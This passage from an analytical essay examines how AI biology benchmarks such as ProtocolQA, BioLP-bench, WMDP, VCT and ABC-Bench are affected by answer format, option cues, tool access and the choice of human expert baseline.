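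At least two reviewers, each with a PhD and three or more years of work as a scientist, rated every task. Benchling kept only the 149 tasks with high ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the scoring list and overall quality. The grader gives an answer zero, one or two marks for each point on the scoring list and multiplies the marks by that point's weight, so a score of 60% means the model earned 60% of the available credit, not that 60% of its answers were right.

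Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 59.2%, and the eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. All of them could search the internet. The benchmark is broader than the tests that plant errors:

| Main purpose of the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checking a plan for mistakes or gaps | 38 |
| Interpreting a measurement or result | 35 |
| Troubleshooting a failed or odd result | 29 |
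| Deciding what to record | 23 |
| Adapting a procedure | 14 |
| Calculating a quantity | 6 |
| Proposing a follow-up experiment | 4 |

Fewer than half of the tasks involve finding a fault in a plan or explaining a failure. A model's overall score could differ from its BioLP-bench score just because the model is good at interpreting results or poor at deciding what to record.

Scores also varied by type of task. According to *BenchBench-Protocol*, models did comparatively well when they could reach a conclusion by reasoning from the evidence in the question. They did worse when they had to judge what an expert would consider most likely or best, which may explain weaker results on troubleshooting and adaptation. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal, who is Benchling's president and one of the benchmark's creators, gives examples of what models miss. Some assumed that a measurement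 gave the result directly, without considering calibration. Others treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or overlooked small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

This fits the idea that models lack tacit knowledge, but the evidence is weak. The explanation comes from an informal reading of failed answers, and some types of task have so few examples that only large differences in score between types mean much. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5's overall score is about 2.4 points either way. If scores vary as much within each type as they do overall, the interval is about 5 points either way for the 29 troubleshooting tasks, 8 points for the 14 adaptation tasks and 14 points for the 4 follow-up tasks.

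Scores also vary by subject. Six of the nine subject areas have more than ten tasks, and among those six, all nine models scored highest on molecular biology and cloning, the area that includes PCR. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.0% there and 56.1% on genomics and sequencing. The 26 molecular biology tasks may just happen to be easy, and for some models the lead is tiny. Models may also know these methods best because people write about them so much. A benchmark with many PCR questions could then overstate a model's skill in other kinds of laboratory work.

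In an interview for *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026), Benchling's head of AI, Nicholas Larus-Stone, offers a broader explanation for the low scores. He calls one end of the range of biology benchmarks "book learning" and says his team thinks its different approach explains why models score lower on BenchBench-Protocol than on some other tests. The scores don't establish this, though it may be right. Benchling deliberately chose difficult tasks, which would lower scores whether or not the tasks were realistic. It also has no human scores on them, so nobody knows whether a working scientist would get 60% or 95%. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it works with AI developers to improve their models on laboratory tasks.

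Another drawback of realism here is that a scientist may change a protocol because of sound reasoning or because of what the lab had on hand that day. Singhal acknowledges that separating the two is part of the work. The expert reviewers presumably removed many arbitrary choices, but a model that proposes a different and equally good change could still lose marks.

### Two protocol scores for Claude Opus 5

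In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, two protocol tests give conflicting results. In the "troubleshooting" test, the model has to detect and fix errors in protocols. In the "understanding" test, which Benchling created, it has to take a protocol from the internet and extend it in new directions. The models had the same tool settings in both tests and could run commands, edit files and search the web.

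| Model | Understanding | Troubleshooting | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.4% | 61.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 68.1% | 66.7% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 59.6% | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.5% | 62.3% | −0.08 |

Opus 5 ranks first on understanding and third on troubleshooting, while Sonnet 5 ranks last on understanding and second on troubleshooting. Three of the models score about the same on both tests, and only Opus 5 scores much higher on understanding than on troubleshooting, a pattern that a difference in difficulty alone would not produce.

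Anthropic does not say how many questions either test has, so the size of the noise is unknown. If every answer is marked right or wrong, the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would reach two standard errors with about 85 independent questions on each test, and would pass the stricter threshold for a pair picked out of six with about 150. Benchmarks of that size are common, so the disagreement could well be real.

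If the gap between the two scores is real, the task descriptions suggest a reason. Extending a working protocol requires planning, and a model can look up how other people have done something similar, whereas finding an error requires noticing that something is wrong. Opus 5 may have improved at extending protocols without improving much at finding errors. Averaging the two scores into a single "protocols" score of 70% would hide that difference, which is the most informative part of the result.

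The model's 59.2% on BenchBench-Protocol is a separate result from its understanding score. Benchling made both tests, and both involve adapting published protocols, but Anthropic does not say they are the same test. If they are closely related, the 19-point difference is a reason to check the version, grading and tools before comparing either score with anything else.

### Invented errors and real ones

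Epoch AI makes two objections to ProtocolQA. First, its errors are artificial, and it's unclear how well they resemble the errors people make. Second, someone who wanted to misuse a public protocol could get the correct version, so it's unclear what the test measures. The second objection also applies to ordinary researchers. Someone whose PCR fails usually has a correct protocol, and the fault is more likely to be in how they carried it out or in their materials. A question about a protocol with the wrong temperature doesn't test whether a model can find that kind of fault. TroubleshootingBench comes closer to testing this because it includes mistakes in carrying out a protocol.

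Invented errors are useful because the answer is known. When a writer changes 58 °C to 80 °C, everyone can agree on what is wrong and where. The cause of a real failure is rarely as clear. A researcher whose gel is empty might lower the annealing temperature and open a fresh tube of enzyme at the same time, get a good band, and never learn which change fixed the problem. A question based on that case would be realistic but have no answer key. Invented errors also let a benchmark maker choose how many errors of each kind to include and produce enough questions to reduce noise in the scores.

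*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds. The researchers planted errors in 2,000 validated protocols, 500 for each of four types of error. They also collected 259 errors from protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and had experts identify and correct them. The model had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. The researchers' own system, also called LabCompiler, repeatedly checks and revises its repairs. One version also uses notes from practice with 400 other invented errors. Both versions run on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

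| System | Type named correctly, invented errors | Type named correctly, real errors | Repair score, invented errors | Repair score, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 43.6% | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9% | 54.4% | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with practice notes | 77.6% | 76.8% | 54.0 | 55.5 |

Repair scores, which run from 0 to 100, are nearly the same for invented and real errors. Practice on invented errors raised the repair score by 9.7 points on real errors and 7.1 points on invented ones, which suggests that the two kinds of error have something in common. The score for naming the type of error rose more, but that gain is less impressive because the system may have learned from the notes how the researchers use their categories.

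This is the best available answer to Epoch AI's first objection, but all three rows use the same underlying model, so they don't show whether different models would keep the same order on both kinds of error. The real errors are also limited to those an expert could find by reading a student team's protocol. They exclude failures that show up only at the bench, such as a badly mixed sample, so the second objection still stands.

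The type of error made a much bigger difference than whether someone invented it. These are the repair scores of two strong models on the invented errors:

| Type of invented error | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value or reagent | 61.2 | 52.6 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| A missing step | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| A vague instruction | 25.3 | 26.8 |

The wrong temperature in the PCR example is the type of error that Claude Opus 5 repairs best. Claude Opus 5 would score well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark made entirely of such errors, but the two would tie on one made of missing steps. Two benchmarks could therefore disagree about a pair of models because their writers favoured different kinds of mistakes, even if both consist of invented errors in similar protocols. Counting the error types in each benchmark is easy and should come before any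 theory about deeper differences in skill.

The low scores on vague instructions also weaken the claim that invented errors always have a clear answer. In one example, "add 500 µL" of a salt solution becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer". A model may detect that the instruction is too vague but have no way to recover the original amount.

Invented errors are good enough for many comparisons between models if the mix of error types is known, but they cannot show how often a model would solve the problems scientists ask for help with. To estimate that, a benchmark maker needs some real failures with known causes, written up in the same format as the invented ones. The benchmark maker can then measure how much each model's score drops from one set to the other. A collection the size of Li and colleagues' would already be useful. With 2,000 invented and 259 real errors, a benchmark maker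 could usually detect a difference of about 0.5 in log-odds between the drops of two models that score near 50%.

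## Checking the effect of answer format, materials and tools

A model can score differently on two tests that contain the same protocol with the same planted error. The tests might differ in whether they list possible answers or require the model to write its own, whether they include the protocol in the question or attach it as a PDF, and whether they allow web searches. Each difference can produce a method effect, which researchers can measure by keeping the questions the same and changing only that feature.

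### What a list of options gives away

In the multiple-choice PCR question, the four possible fixes were to anneal at 58 °C, double the time at 72 °C, use half as much primer, or run fewer cycles. A model with only a rough idea of PCR can eliminate the last two, because both would reduce the amount of copied DNA. It then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

The list also shows what kind of answer the question writer wants. All four options change a setting in the protocol, so the model doesn't need to consider a spoiled enzyme or a damaged DNA sample. Even without reading the protocol, the model could guess that it doesn't anneal at 58 °C, since one option suggests changing to that temperature. That option is also the only one that gives an exact value.

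### Scores from the options alone

Researchers can test how much the answer options reveal by showing a model the options without the question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The biology part has 1,273 four-option questions, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% from the options alone, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's reported training data ends before WMDP's release, so that model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

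All three models chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the total. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 180. The cues are therefore in the questions, not in one model's habits. Some are very simple. For example, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts that figure at 42%, and reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct where they appear.

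O'Brien and colleagues then separated the 405 questions from the other 868 and compared three models. They had trained one on unfiltered text and the other two on text filtered to remove documents about sensitive biology, with a strong filter for one and a weak filter for the other.

| Training text | All questions | The 405 answerable from options | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
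| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full test, the weak-filter model scores slightly higher than the strong-filter model. Its lead comes entirely from the 405 questions, where it is 7.7 points ahead. On the other 868, it is 0.8 points behind, a difference of about seven questions, which is too small to be meaningful. Ranking these two models by overall score would therefore mostly measure how well they use the answer options.

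The same researchers also tested the models without showing them the list of answers, by calculating the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. In this format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The format also affected which safety method looked more effective at suppressing knowledge. Filtering did slightly better without the list, while a rival method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful topics did slightly better on multiple choice.

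A high score from the options alone does not always mean that a question is bad. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes some knowledge. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* asks models to guess the missing question as well as the answer, and uses a second model to check whether the guess matches the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning for the same purpose and found both kinds of strategy.

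A model that reconstructs a multiple-choice question from its answer options does little harm to a test of facts, but it is a bigger problem for a troubleshooting test. If the model guesses "the annealing temperature was probably wrong" from the four options alone, it knows something about PCR but has not found an error in a protocol.

Options-only results also need to be compared with what luck would produce. The sparse autoencoder researchers gave a small model, gemma-2b-it, each WMDP question with the options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and it still did so for 39 of them after the researchers deleted the question and left only the options. But a model that always chose the same option, whatever the order, would be right by luck about a quarter of the time, which is close to the 23% (39 of 172) found here. The result therefore doesn't prove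 that the options reveal the answer, though the model's success on those 39 questions is still poor evidence that it understood them.

WMDP mostly tests facts, so these figures do not transfer to ProtocolQA, which needs its own options-only run. Benchmark makers can also prevent some of the problem. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends producing right and wrong options in the same way, so that style doesn't distinguish them. It also recommends pairs of questions in which changing one detail changes the answer. For PCR, one protocol could anneal at 80 °C, while another anneals at 58 °C but allows only half the time the enzyme needs at 72 °C. If both questions have the same four options, a model that ignores the protocol and gives the same answer each time can get at most one right.

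### ProtocolQA with and without options

OpenAI has tested the same models on ProtocolQA with and without multiple-choice options. The September 2024 version of its *o1 system card* gave multiple-choice results for 108 questions. For the December version, the company removed the options from 108 questions and asked for short written answers. It also had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the open version.

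The December text gives the open scores only relative to each other and to the scientists' median of 42%. Both models scored below that median, and o1-preview scored 8 points above GPT-4o, so the upper limits are 42% for o1-preview and 34% for GPT-4o. The table also includes BioLP-bench scores, where GPT-4o's score is calculated from the gap between it and o1-preview in the same report.

| Who took the test | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | ProtocolQA, open answers | BioLP-bench |
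|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | Below 34% | About 20% |
| o1-preview | 81% | Below 42% | 36% |
| Human experts | 79% | 42% (median) | 38% |

ProtocolQA's answer options seem to account for much of the idea that BioLP-bench is "twice as hard". Without them, experts score only 4 points higher on ProtocolQA than on BioLP-bench, and o1-preview scores at most 6 points higher. The three expert scores come from different groups of people, so the exact differences between them mean little, but that can't explain why o1-preview lost at least 39 points when the options were removed.

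The gap between the two models was also smaller on open answers than on multiple choice. On multiple choice, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 24 points, or 1.30 in log-odds after correcting for a 20% chance of guessing right. On open answers it led by 8 points, or between 0.34 and 0.61 in log-odds if it scored between 20% and 42%. So o1-preview may have been especially good at using the answer options. The evidence is only suggestive, because the change in the gap is between 1.3 and 2.1 standard errors if the scores are independent.

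The testing method may also explain some of the narrowing. For the multiple-choice results in September, OpenAI gave each model 32 attempts at a question and took the most common answer. This helps when a model's most common answer is the right one, which is likely to happen more often with a stronger model. If the open version used single attempts, that difference caused part of the narrowing. OpenAI may also have used a newer version of GPT-4o in December.

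On the open version, every model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still scored below the experts' 54%, and so did GPT-6 Astra later. On the multiple-choice version, o1-preview had already matched the experts in 2024. Open answers may test troubleshooting better, as OpenAI suggests by calling them harder and more realistic. But progress could also be slow because the answer key rejects reasonable fixes that the question writer did not think of.

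### No fixed discount for multiple choice

Removing the answer options affects scores by different amounts on different tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that multiple-choice scores were 9.2 points higher than open-ended scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On a test of factual recall about AI, multiple-choice scores were 1.0 point lower, which was not a significant difference.

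The measured effect of answer format also depends on how graders treat partly correct answers. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about space and movement in video, GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions in both formats and scored 55.5% on multiple choice and 45.0% on open answers under strict grading. Another 20% of its open answers were partly correct. Giving half marks for these answers would raise the open score to 55.0% and almost eliminate the difference.

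Answer format can also change how models rank. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the options from questions in two hard academic benchmarks and had a model compare each written answer with a reference answer. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple-choice scoring did, and the rankings of several models changed significantly. Two biology benchmarks could therefore rank models differently because of format alone, although the result may not apply to protocol repairs, which have much longer answers than academic questions.

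Some tests combine open answers with multiple choice. In BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, the system first writes an open answer, and a second model then matches it to an option. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) points out that the result depends on whether the second model can see the original analysis and whether it may refuse to choose. Forcing a choice raises accuracy but encourages guessing. Labelling a score "multiple-choice" doesn't show which of these setups produced it.

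The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for two sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Each question has one correct option in the first set and several in the second. The four Meta models in the report scored 70% to 77% on the first set and 29% to 42% on the second. They ranked in the same order on both, but the sets contain different questions, so the format may not have caused all of the drop.

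### What changed between LAB-Bench and LABBench2

The same difficulty affects the largest recent comparison. Laurent and colleagues tested current models on LAB-Bench and its successor, LABBench2, and compared matching families of tasks. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the task.

The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including open answers and the need to read files or find sources. But they also wrote mostly new questions and used longer protocols in ProtocolQA2, so the totals don't show how many of the 26 to 46 points came from removing the answer options. The drop does show that LABBench2 is harder, which is useful if models are close to full marks on the old version.

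LABBench2 also contains much cleaner comparisons, in which the question stays the same and only the delivery of the material changes.

| Task | How the model gets the material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about 101 figures and 100 tables | As an image, inside the full paper, or by finding the paper itself | Accuracy falls at each step |
| Questions about DNA sequences | In the prompt, as a file, or by looking up the sequence | The prompt is slightly better than a file; looking it up gives very poor results |
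| Plans for building DNA constructs | The same three ways | With tools, two models do better with files than with the prompt; looking it up gives very poor results |

Models read figures and especially tables well when they receive the right image. Much of the difficulty in the full task is finding the paper and then the right part of it, so a model that scores low on that task may still be able to interpret figures. Likewise, a model could fail a question about a PCR protocol in a long PDF because it never found the annealing step. Giving the model the same protocol as plain text would show whether that happened.

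Files can make some tasks easier. The construct-building tasks often involve sequences of 3,000 DNA letters or more, which a model can process more easily with code than by copying them from a prompt. But there are only 14 of these tasks, so each is worth about 7 points, and small score differences are weak evidence of an effect.

Technical problems can look like lack of skill. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on the file version were artificially low because OpenAI's programming interface did not accept the necessary file types. A reader who saw only a table of results could not tell that failure from an inability to analyse DNA.

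### How tools change the comparison

Laurent and colleagues also ran the models with and without web search and code execution. Search helped most with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. Running code greatly improved results on DNA sequences, particularly on tasks involving calculation. Tools helped much less with specialised databases, where a model has to find the right record and then extract an exact value.

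On the DNA tasks, tools also made the models' scores more alike. Two benchmarks could therefore give conflicting results without either containing an error. Without tools, one model might score much higher than another because it is better at manipulating long strings of letters unaided, but the gap could almost disappear on a benchmark that lets both run code.

Meta's researchers found a similarly large effect on LitQA2, a LAB-Bench task that asks about details in particular papers. The models scored below human experts without tools and above them with a search tool. But Meta had loaded the tool with every paper the questions referred to, which made the search much easier than searching the whole internet. The company acknowledges that good tools may hide differences between models.

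AI systems still need to plan when they have tools. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI systems Python and primer-design software, then asked for complete plans to build or design DNA constructs. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 30.6% of attempts. Systems often designed two primers that were each suitable but could not work together, for example because they attach to DNA at very different temperatures. The researchers did not run the same tasks without tools, so this doesn't show how much the tools helped.

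ProtocolQA's questions use altered versions of published protocols, so a model with web search might find the original and compare the two. That is a reasonable way to solve the problem, but it tests searching and comparing more than reasoning from a failed result. TroubleshootingBench prevents this by using private protocols. Anyone comparing the two benchmarks should run each with and without search.

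### A controlled test of answer format

To measure the effect of format on ProtocolQA, a researcher can give the same items to the same models under four conditions:

1. The protocol, the question and the options.
2. The protocol and the question, with a written answer.
3. The options alone.
4. The question and the options, without the protocol.

The third condition measures how much clues in the options help models. The fourth shows whether models need to read the protocol or can choose a likely fix from the description of the failure alone. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with questions about videos. Models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they could not see the video. Changing the order or labels of the options made little difference.

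The researcher should first remove questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as "Which of these changes would help most?" O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 of the 1,273 WMDP questions from their version without answer options for such reasons. The researcher should then run the remaining items in random order, shuffle the options, and start a new conversation for each item so that a model can't reuse what it saw earlier. Tools, time limits and the number of attempts should be the same across formats. Human specialists can't forget a list of options, so each person should see any given item in only one format.

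Total scores don't show which questions a model gets right in only one format, so the researcher should compare the formats item by item. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of long audio recordings, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. They were right in both formats 21% of the time, wrong in both 15%, right only on multiple choice 19%, and right only on open answers 6%. In the other 39%, the open answer was partly correct. When a model failed the open question completely, it still chose the correct option 56% of the time, which is more than blind guessing can explain.

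Answer options can mislead a model as well as help it. On one item in the 6%, all five models wrote the correct answer without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the list.

For a protocol benchmark, the main patterns would suggest different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All models drop by a similar amount in log-odds without options, and options-only scores are near chance | Open answers are harder for everyone | Look elsewhere for the cause of disagreements between models |
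| One model drops much more than the others and has a high options-only score | That model benefits from clues in the options | Compare the models again without the items it can answer from the options |
| One model drops much more, but its options-only score is near chance | It recognises a good fix more easily than it produces one, or the grader dislikes its style of answer | Have specialists read its rejected answers |
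| Models score nearly as well without the protocol as with it | The description of the failure or the options are enough | Add pairs of protocols that need different fixes |
| Several models are right on open answers but wrong on multiple choice | A wrong option is too attractive, or the key is wrong | Have specialists review those items |

To explain Ivanov's puzzle, the researcher would also need a multiple-choice version of BioLP-bench, in which the harmless changes could serve as the wrong options. Each model would then have four scores, from ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench with and without options. If the original tests rank two models differently but the rankings match when both tests use the same format, format is the likely cause. If the rankings still differ in both formats, the more likely cause is the protocols, the errors or the search for the mistake, although listing the changes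 as options would make that search much easier.

ProtocolQA's 108 items are probably too few to reliably detect even a discrepancy of 1.0 in log-odds for models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the researcher would have to write more items.

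## Checking the expert baseline

In May 2026, OpenAI compared its new model GPT-5.5 Instant and several others with human experts on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Every model beat the experts on virology, and every model lost to them on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. The two expert scores are different kinds of baseline, because OpenAI described the 22.1% on virology as the median expert's score and the 54% on ProtocolQA as a "consensus" score. The results therefore don't establish that models have overtaken virologists but not laboratory scientists in general.

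Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changed both labels. It gives the 22.1% as the mean score of 36 virologists and the 54% as the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI also raised the score to beat from 22.1% to 31%, which it got by rounding up the existing score of the virologist at the 78th percentile (30.8%).

The new labels are probably the right ones. Free-text answers have no obvious "consensus", and the median of 42% that OpenAI gave in December 2024 also came from 19 scientists. If they are the same 19 people, the figures look like this:

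| Test | Experts | Typical expert | Expert at about the 80th percentile | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 36 virologists | 22.1% (mean) | 31% | 55.5% | 55.78% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory work | 42% (median) | 54% | 43.5% | 41.36% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | At most 36.4% | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.44% |

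On ProtocolQA, both models score about the same as the typical expert and below the strong expert. The gap of one or two points from the typical expert isn't meaningful on 108 questions. By OpenAI's count, both models pass three of its four troubleshooting tests. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass all four if the ProtocolQA threshold were the expert median.

Using the same statistic on both tests doesn't remove the disagreement. When Astra is compared with the strong expert, its results on ProtocolQA and VCT differ by 1.54 in log-odds. Compared with the typical expert, Astra is 0.03 below on ProtocolQA and 1.49 above on VCT, a difference of 1.52. The choice of statistic determines whether Astra is below the expert on ProtocolQA or about level, but it doesn't explain why Astra does so much better against experts in virology.

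### Medians, percentiles and group answers

Suppose the same five experts and one model take two tests:

| Who took the test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 45% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 55% | 30% |
| Expert 4 | 60% | 40% |
| Expert 5 | 75% | 55% |
| Median expert | 55% | 30% |
| 80th percentile | 63% | 43% |
| Model | 59% | 38% |

The model scores 59% on Test A and 38% on Test B. Both scores are above the median and below the 80th percentile, so whether the model beats "experts" depends on which baseline is used. The tests agree, since the model beats three of the five people on each. But a company that used the 80th percentile for Test A and the median for Test B would report that its model had overtaken experts only on Test B.

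Percentiles are also unreliable in small groups. The 43% comes from a common method that interpolates between the fourth and fifth scores, and two other standard methods give 40% and 52%. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench depends on the scores of two or three people near the top of a group of 12. Even if OpenAI drew those 12 at random from all suitable scientists, there is a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that none of them is in the top fifth.

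Luck raises the high percentiles when each person answers only a few questions. If 36 equally skilled virologists each had a 22% chance of getting any question right and answered 20 questions, some would get two right and others seven, and the 80th percentile would be about 30%. That is almost the threshold OpenAI uses for VCT. The real virologists surely differ in skill, but part of the gap between 22.1% and 31% is probably luck.

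A true consensus score is the share of questions on which the group's most common answer is right. OpenAI still uses one for its fourth test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, where the experts' consensus score is 80%. Voting corrects some individual mistakes. If five people each get 60% of a set of two-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time. A model that scores below the consensus may therefore still beat every member of the group.

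### Which questions the experts answered

SecureBio gave each virologist a subset of VCT questions chosen to fit their declared specialties, according to its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. This should raise the experts' scores, because nobody had to answer questions about unfamiliar methods.

The fairest comparison gives the model the same questions as each expert. SecureBio did this for several models. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists (about 34 of the 36) on their own question sets. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test and beat 75%. That model would have passed OpenAI's later threshold of 31% for doing better than the 80th-percentile expert. The gap between 75% and 80% is only one or two virologists, so it hardly matters for a model that scores 55%, but it could change the result for a model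 near the threshold.

OpenAI does not say whether the 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench worked within their own fields. The protocols cover virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and a protein engineer may not be an expert in growing viruses. Most laboratory biologists would recognise the procedures in ProtocolQA, so working outside their specialties would lower the experts' scores more on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA. A model that has read about all four fields would not have this disadvantage. This could explain some of the pattern in the 2026 scores, and OpenAI could check by separating each expert's answers within their field from the rest.

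The answer format has to match as well. A VCT question offers four to ten statements, and a test-taker earns the point only by choosing every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a six-statement question right only 26% of the time, so specialists could average 22.1% while still judging most statements correctly.

Companies have not always tested models in that format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined safety reports for three models released in spring 2025. OpenAI had given o3 and its predecessor o1 an easier version of VCT with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio used the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Comparing the 59% with the experts' 22.1% would have exaggerated the models' lead and missed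 the improvement from o1 to o3. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to a chart of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had to warn readers that the virologists had taken the harder version and the model the easier one.

Even the set of questions can change. OpenAI's May and July reports describe 350 virology questions, while its September report describes 322, the number in SecureBio's published test. All three reports give the same expert score of 22.1%.

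### When biologists have to program

ABC-Bench, another SecureBio test, illustrates how much working conditions matter. It gives AI agents (models that can use software tools) three practical tasks on a computer. One is to design short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence by Gibson assembly, a routine laboratory method. Another is to write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between tubes. The third concerns the safety screening of DNA orders.

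*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its human baseline in unusual detail. The participants had a PhD in a field such as molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience. Each also had at least a year of work in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished, and could not use AI. In total they worked for 175 hours.

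Every model beat the median expert on every task, but the averages hide what happened. On the DNA design task, 12 experts averaged 0.33 out of 1. The Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.75 and 0.76. One hundredth of a point separates them, yet Kimi is at the 58th percentile of the experts and Qwen at the 92nd. So Kimi beat seven experts and Qwen beat 11, which means that four people scored about 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score and is also at the 92nd percentile, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. Those five scores add up to 4.0. An average of 0.33 over 12 people also gives a total of 4.0, so the other seven scored about zero. (Scores like these would have a standard error of 0.12, which is the figure Liu and colleagues report.)

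The median expert on this task therefore scored about zero, and beating that score proves very little. By the same reasoning, seven of the 13 experts scored close to zero on the screening task. Some experts could do the task and others couldn't, so their scores didn't cluster around 0.33.

Programming is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, but still found errors in both the code's logic and the biology. They point out that a biologist would normally design such fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool, not by writing a script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The result supports the claim that models can do these tasks with code better than most of the people SecureBio hired, but not that they design DNA fragments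 better than biologists do.

The five-hour limit may also have affected the experts' scores. The experts completed 34 scored attempts, and Liu and colleagues excluded two incomplete ones. If the 175 hours cover all 36, the average attempt took 4.9 hours, so many people were probably still working when their time ran out. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback after the first task would have raised later scores, because people could have spent less time on background reading and more on checking their work.

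### Time, pay, tools and skipped questions

Few benchmark makers report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit for the people tested. Biology benchmarks may be better or worse, but readers can't assume that an expert score comes with a description of how the experts were tested.

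McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what companies should report about tests of chemical and biological ability. Their standard, which draws on 2025 research about human baselines by Wei and others, requires the following at a minimum:

- the number of people and their qualifications, including their field
- a summary of their scores
- the time they had and the resources they could use

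Companies earn full credit if they also explain how they recruited and motivated people, give the uncertainty in the human score, disclose differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and report how long a typical question took.

Experts' pay matters because unmotivated experts score below their ability, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. ABC-Bench paid experts $200 for up to five hours of work, which can come to as little as $40 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of good practice in which experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

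Experts' internet access and software can raise or lower their baseline relative to a model's score. A scientist who half remembers the right annealing temperature for a PCR can look it up online in a minute. If the internet is not allowed, the test measures memory, which gives a model an advantage it would not have in a real laboratory. Software that suits programmers favours the model, as in ABC-Bench, while a design tool familiar to biologists would favour the experts.

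Benchmark developers need to decide how to score skipped questions before anyone takes the test. Suppose an expert leaves 40 of 100 questions blank and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Her score is 36% if blanks count as wrong and 60% if they are excluded. A model that answers every question and scores 45% would beat her under the first rule but lose to her under the second.

A useful description of the experts in a baseline includes their recent experience with the methods on the test as well as their training, because training alone is hard to interpret. The graduate students who took BioLP-bench in 2024 probably scored lower than PhD scientists would have, but a student who runs PCRs every day may troubleshoot them better than a professor who hasn't done lab work in ten years.

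### Could the baselines explain the 2026 results?

Astra trails the strong expert by 0.51 in log-odds on ProtocolQA. If that gap held on every test, and the experts on the other tests were weaker or worked under worse conditions, a strong expert would score 68% on VCT instead of 31%, and 61% on TroubleshootingBench instead of 36.4%. If Astra's lead on VCT held on every test instead, and the ProtocolQA group was exceptional, an ordinary strong expert would score 20% on ProtocolQA instead of 54%.

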